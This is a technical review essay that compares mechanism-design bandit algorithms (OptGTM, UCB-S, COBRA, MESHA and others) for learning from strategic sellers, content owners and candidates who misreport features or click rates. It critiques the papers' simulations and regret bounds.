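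This is good evidence that LinUCB can fail even when sellers cannot compute an equilibrium, since trial and error is enough to cause the failure. The evidence about OptGTM is weaker, because the simulated sellers cannot try the lies that would most harm its performance. A seller keeps the same false features for a whole epoch, so it cannot build up a good record and then exaggerate, or lie only for the customers it would otherwise lose. It also cannot disguise which customer it is facing. Such fixed lies may well be consistent in the sense of Corollary E.9. For example, they always are if the function multiplies each product feature by the matching customer feature and no seller reports a feature as exactly zero.

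It is also unclear whether the grim trigger contributed anything. If the sellers shared the rounds equally, each would be selected 2,000 times per epoch. The limit on exaggeration, d log(T)√n, would then be about 2,060 even before constants, or more than 1 per selection, so the separate regressions could explain the whole result. Running LinUCB with separate regressions and no exclusions would settle this, but the paper compares OptGTM only with ordinary LinUCB.

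Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that gradient ascent may not lead to a Nash equilibrium, so the simulation does not directly test Theorem 5.2. It also cannot show how regret grows with the number of sellers, K, because it has only five. The customers and products are synthetic, so we don't yet know how OptGTM would perform on a real platform, where rewards may not be linear in the features and sellers join and leave.

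## How does the paper relate to the clickbait work and to other truthful learning?

These four researchers had used the threat of permanent exclusion before the 2024 paper. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) applied it to videos, holiday flats and articles whose owners exaggerate in the headline or thumbnail.

### The strategic click-bandit

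In their model, the strategic click-bandit, each arm has a value μ, its average reward after a click, which its owner cannot change. The owner chooses the arm's click rate s, the probability that a user who sees the arm clicks on it. Owners choose s after the learner announces its algorithm and before the first round, and keep it for all T rounds. In each round, the learner shows one arm. If the user clicks, the arm's owner gains one click and the learner observes a reward with mean μ. Otherwise, the owner gains nothing and the learner observes no reward. The learner does not know s or μ at the start, but it can estimate both.

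Owners want as many clicks as possible. A platform wants clicks too, but not from people who will be disappointed. The paper's main example of the learner's utility from showing an arm is

u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)².

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty, with weight λ, for a mismatch between how attractive the item looks and how good it is. The click rate that maximises u is (1 + 1/(2λ))μ, slightly above the value itself, so a little salesmanship is welcome. With λ = 5 and μ = 0.8, the desired click rate is 0.88, which gives u = 0.672. A click rate of 1 gives 0.6, so it costs the learner 0.072 per round. (The preprint prints a cost of at least 0.1, but its formula gives 0.072.)

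As with contexts, knowledge alone does not protect the learner. If it knows every value and always shows the most valuable arm, that arm's owner wins every round whatever the headline, and so picks a click rate of 1. If the learner also knows the click rates and shows the arm with the highest u, the best arm only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. A runner-up worth 0.7 can reach at most u = 0.51, so an arm worth 0.8 can still win with a click rate of 1. Against a runner-up worth 0.78, which can reach 0.64, it has to stop at about 0.96. In both cases the learner shows the right arm, unlike the greedy learner with contexts, but its regret is still linear in every equilibrium because the arm has the wrong headline.

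### Screening out clickbait

The remedy is an algorithm called UCB-S, for "upper confidence bound with screening". It shows the remaining arm with the highest optimistic estimate of μ and ignores click rates when choosing. After n showings and m clicks, its margin of error is √(2 log T / n) for the arm's click rate and √(2 log T / m) for its value. UCB-S computes the ideal click rates for the values that are still plausible. It excludes the arm for good if the plausible click rates are all above those ideal ones or all below them. If it has excluded every arm, it shows them at random for the rest of the game, whereas GGTM and OptGTM stop selecting.

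In a game of 50,000 rounds, an arm with a value of 0.8 and a click rate of 1 lasts about 6,600 showings on average. An arm with the ideal click rate is almost certainly safe.

Owners can still exaggerate within the margins of error. If the best arm survives, the learner shows it at least about T/K times in expectation, which is enough to measure its click rate accurately. In equilibrium, its owner therefore stays within about √(K log T / T) of the ideal. Ignoring constants, this margin is 0.03 for four arms and 50,000 rounds. The learner shows an arm whose value is Δ below the best only about log T / Δ² times in expectation. It can then measure the arm's click rate only to within about Δ, so the owner can exaggerate by that much. Owners of bad arms therefore exaggerate more than owners of good ones, but the learner rarely shows the bad arms.

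Kleine Buening and colleagues add up these losses and prove that regret in every equilibrium is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm that has an equilibrium, there is a case in which regret is at least of order √(KT) in every equilibrium. The case uses u = sμ, under which the learner and the owners all benefit from high click rates. This leaves essentially the ordinary problem of finding the best arm, where worst-case regret is already of order √(KT). In the worst case, then, strategic owners increase regret by no more than constant and logarithmic factors.

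The simulation has four arms with values of 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675, and runs for 20 epochs of 50,000 rounds. Every owner starts with a click rate of 1 and adjusts it after each epoch by approximate gradient ascent. Under the standard UCB algorithm, which does no screening, click rates stay close to 1. At those rates, even a learner that always showed the best arm would lose 0.153 per round, or about 7,700 per epoch.

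UCB-S does worse than this at first. With all click rates at 1, its rule excludes all four arms after roughly 8,700 rounds, and it chooses at random for the rest of the epoch. The owners then moderate their headlines. The best arm's click rate settles near its ideal of 0.825, the others stay further from theirs, and regret falls well below that of standard UCB. This is better evidence that the threat of exclusion works than the later simulation of OptGTM, because separate regressions might explain all of that result.

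### What changed between the two papers

| | Clickbait (2023) | Contexts (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner manipulates | Click rate | Reported list of d features |
| How often | Once, before the first round | Every round |
| What the learner can measure | Click rate and value | Reward, but never the true context |
| Best arm | The same in every round | Can change every round |
| Regret in every equilibrium | √(KT), with a matching lower bound | dK²√(KT), under Assumption 2 |

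The clickbait bound is tighter largely because the best arm never changes. Its owner has the most to lose from exclusion and so avoids it, and the learner doesn't need the other arms. The clickbait bound therefore avoids the losses from excluding best arms, which produce the factor K² in the 2024 bound. The learner in the clickbait model can also measure the manipulated quantity directly by counting clicks.

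The clickbait paper left open whether UCB-S still works if owners can change their headlines during the game. The 2024 paper allows strategies that depend on everything an arm has seen, but these strategies concern contexts rather than headlines, so the question about UCB-S remains. A good record would help a clickbaiter because UCB-S averages an arm's click rate over the whole game. An arm worth 0.8 that kept its click rate at 0.88 for 20,000 showings could then switch to 1 for nearly 16,000 more before exclusion, whereas a new arm could keep a rate of 1 for only 6,600.

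### When the lie is about something else, or comes from the user

Both papers trace the study of strategic arms to Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg (2019). In that model, as Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, the selected arm receives the reward, passes on as much as it likes to the learner and keeps the rest. The learner holds a kind of auction based on what the arms pass on, rather than trying to find out what they really earn. A grim trigger like the 2024 one would be of little use there, because it relies on rewards that the arms cannot alter.

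Users can also misreport contexts. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) considers people who arrive once, report their own context and receive one of K treatments or products. For example, a volunteer in a clinical trial might misreport past side effects to avoid a less established drug. The threat of exclusion cannot deter people who arrive only once, so lying has to be unprofitable within the round.

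Their mechanism starts from Thompson sampling, which selects each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. Each context therefore has its own lottery over the arms. Some users may prefer another context's lottery, so a linear program changes the lotteries as little as possible until nobody expects to gain by lying about their context. With two contexts, one crude solution is to give both groups of users the average of their two lotteries, so that their reports make no difference.

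Honesty is exactly optimal under this mechanism, and regret grows like log T. Hu and Duan prove this for two possible contexts and use simulations for more than two. The result does not contradict the 2024 conjecture about exact incentive compatibility, because the users' interests are much closer to the learner's than the arms' interests are. A user wants the arm that looks best for that user and objects only to being experimented on, while an arm wants to be selected regardless of its quality.

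*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a later paper Kleine Buening worked on, considers people who may misreport their preferences when giving the feedback that trains a system. One lemma shows that if the learner takes the median of their weights for each feature, someone who values a feature positively cannot turn a negative median positive by lying.

### COBRA: judging each seller by the others

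Verma and colleagues also study arms that misreport their contexts. Their algorithm, COBRA, selects arms as LinUCB does, with one set of weights fitted to all the arms' data. To check an arm, it fits a second set of weights to only the other arms' data, so that the arm being checked cannot distort them, and applies these weights to that arm's reports. It excludes the arm if a pessimistic total of the predicted rewards exceeds an optimistic total of the observed ones.

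COBRA pools the data, which avoids the factor of √K in OptGTM's regret. When sellers are honest, COBRA's regret is about d√T, and no seller can gain more than about d√T selections by lying. This guarantee is approximate and assumes that no seller under-reports or colludes, and it does not settle the 2024 conjecture.

The check also works badly if the other sellers are lying. Suppose contexts are single numbers and θ* = 1. Four sellers are each worth 0.4 but report 0.8, and a fifth is worth 0.6 and reports it honestly. COBRA scores everyone with the same weight, so the highest report wins and it never selects the fifth seller. It lowers the shared weight to 0.5 to fit the rewards. Each of the four then seems to deliver exactly what it promised when checked against the others' data, so COBRA excludes nobody and loses 0.2 in every round. OptGTM would learn a weight of 0.5 for each of the four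 and 1 for the fifth, and would correctly choose the fifth.

The fifth seller could respond by exaggerating too, so this may not be an equilibrium. But COBRA's bound for every equilibrium, about d√T + √(KT), excludes such cases because it assumes that the optimistic estimate for a report is at least what the report would be worth if true. In the example, the estimate is about 0.4 and the report would be worth 0.8. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that when several sellers exaggerate, they cannot derive guarantees without further assumptions.

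In their simulations, COBRA has lower regret than both LinUCB and OptGTM, even when sellers are honest. The dishonest sellers inflate their features by a random 10 to 20 percent and do not react to the algorithm, so the comparison gives little evidence about incentives.

### MESHA: finding the best candidate

Li and Zhong adapt the grim trigger to their hiring platform, where weak candidates can coordinate their reports to keep the best one from being interviewed. The leading methods allow this because they allocate interviews to learn the weights as precisely as possible, and interviewing a candidate whose reported features are a blend of the others' may seem redundant. In Li and Zhong's example, two candidates worth 0.45 report (0, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9), and the best candidate, worth 0.5, reports (0, 1/2, 1/6) and gets no interviews. This outcome depends on the best candidate misreporting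 too. The best candidate's true features are (0.5, 0, 0), and reporting them would have led to interviews, at least until the rivals adjusted their reports.

MESHA avoids the problem by interviewing all remaining candidates equally often. At the end of each stage, it applies a grim trigger and then keeps roughly the better-scoring half. The equal interviews probably matter more than the trigger, which predicts a candidate's rewards with weights fitted to those same rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues warned against this. If a candidate's true value is fixed and positive, these predictions cannot total more than the rewards, apart from noise. The trigger should therefore almost never exclude anyone.

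Li and Zhong tested MESHA with eight candidates and three features. Their table gives these rates of failure to name the best candidate:

| Interviews | MESHA | OptGTM | Sequential Halving | Successive Rejects | OD-LinBAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.1% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 81.6% |
| 300 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 16.8% | 12.0% | 95.0% |
| 800 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 100% |

Sequential Halving and Successive Rejects ignore features altogether, while OD-LinBAI uses the reported features to allocate interviews. (The text of the paper gives higher failure rates for MESHA, 18.8% at 60 interviews and 5.6% at 800.)

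The collapse of OD-LinBAI is convincing. MESHA's lead over the methods that ignore features is less convincing, because it seems to come from the particular lies in the simulation. Each candidate reports the same false vector every time, so a regression on that candidate's data can learn only its average score. The penalty on large weights shrinks the estimated score towards zero, but shrinks it less if the vector is long. The best candidate's false vector is about twice as long as the runner-up's. A calculation of the final comparison between these two gives a failure rate of about 12% after 60 interviews and 3.6% after 800, almost exactly the figures in the table. If the lengths were swapped, the runner-up would win that comparison more than half the time after 60 interviews.

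With 64 candidates and 1,500 interviews, MESHA failed in 20% to 36% of trials as the number of features rose from 3 to 24, and OptGTM failed in 32% to 46%. OptGTM's higher failure rate is unsurprising, since the method is designed to collect reward along the way.

Li and Zhong also criticise OptGTM's theory, claiming that it assumes all lies are consistent, so that every arm passes the trigger automatically. They cite Lemma E.1 of the 2024 paper, but that lemma applies only if some fixed set of weights fits an arm's reports. In that case, the learner's margin of error very probably contains those weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the lemma to honest arms, which trivially meet the condition, to show that these arms pass the trigger. For dishonest arms, the bound for every equilibrium relies on Assumption 2 and Lemma E.3, which does not require such weights. Only Corollary E.9, on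 consistent lies, imposes the condition on all arms.

The two weak candidates in Li and Zhong's example satisfy the condition, although Li and Zhong also say that they violate it. With weights (0, 0.5, 0.5), both reports predict 0.45, which is what each candidate is worth. It would have been better to criticize Assumption 2, since the general bound does depend on it.
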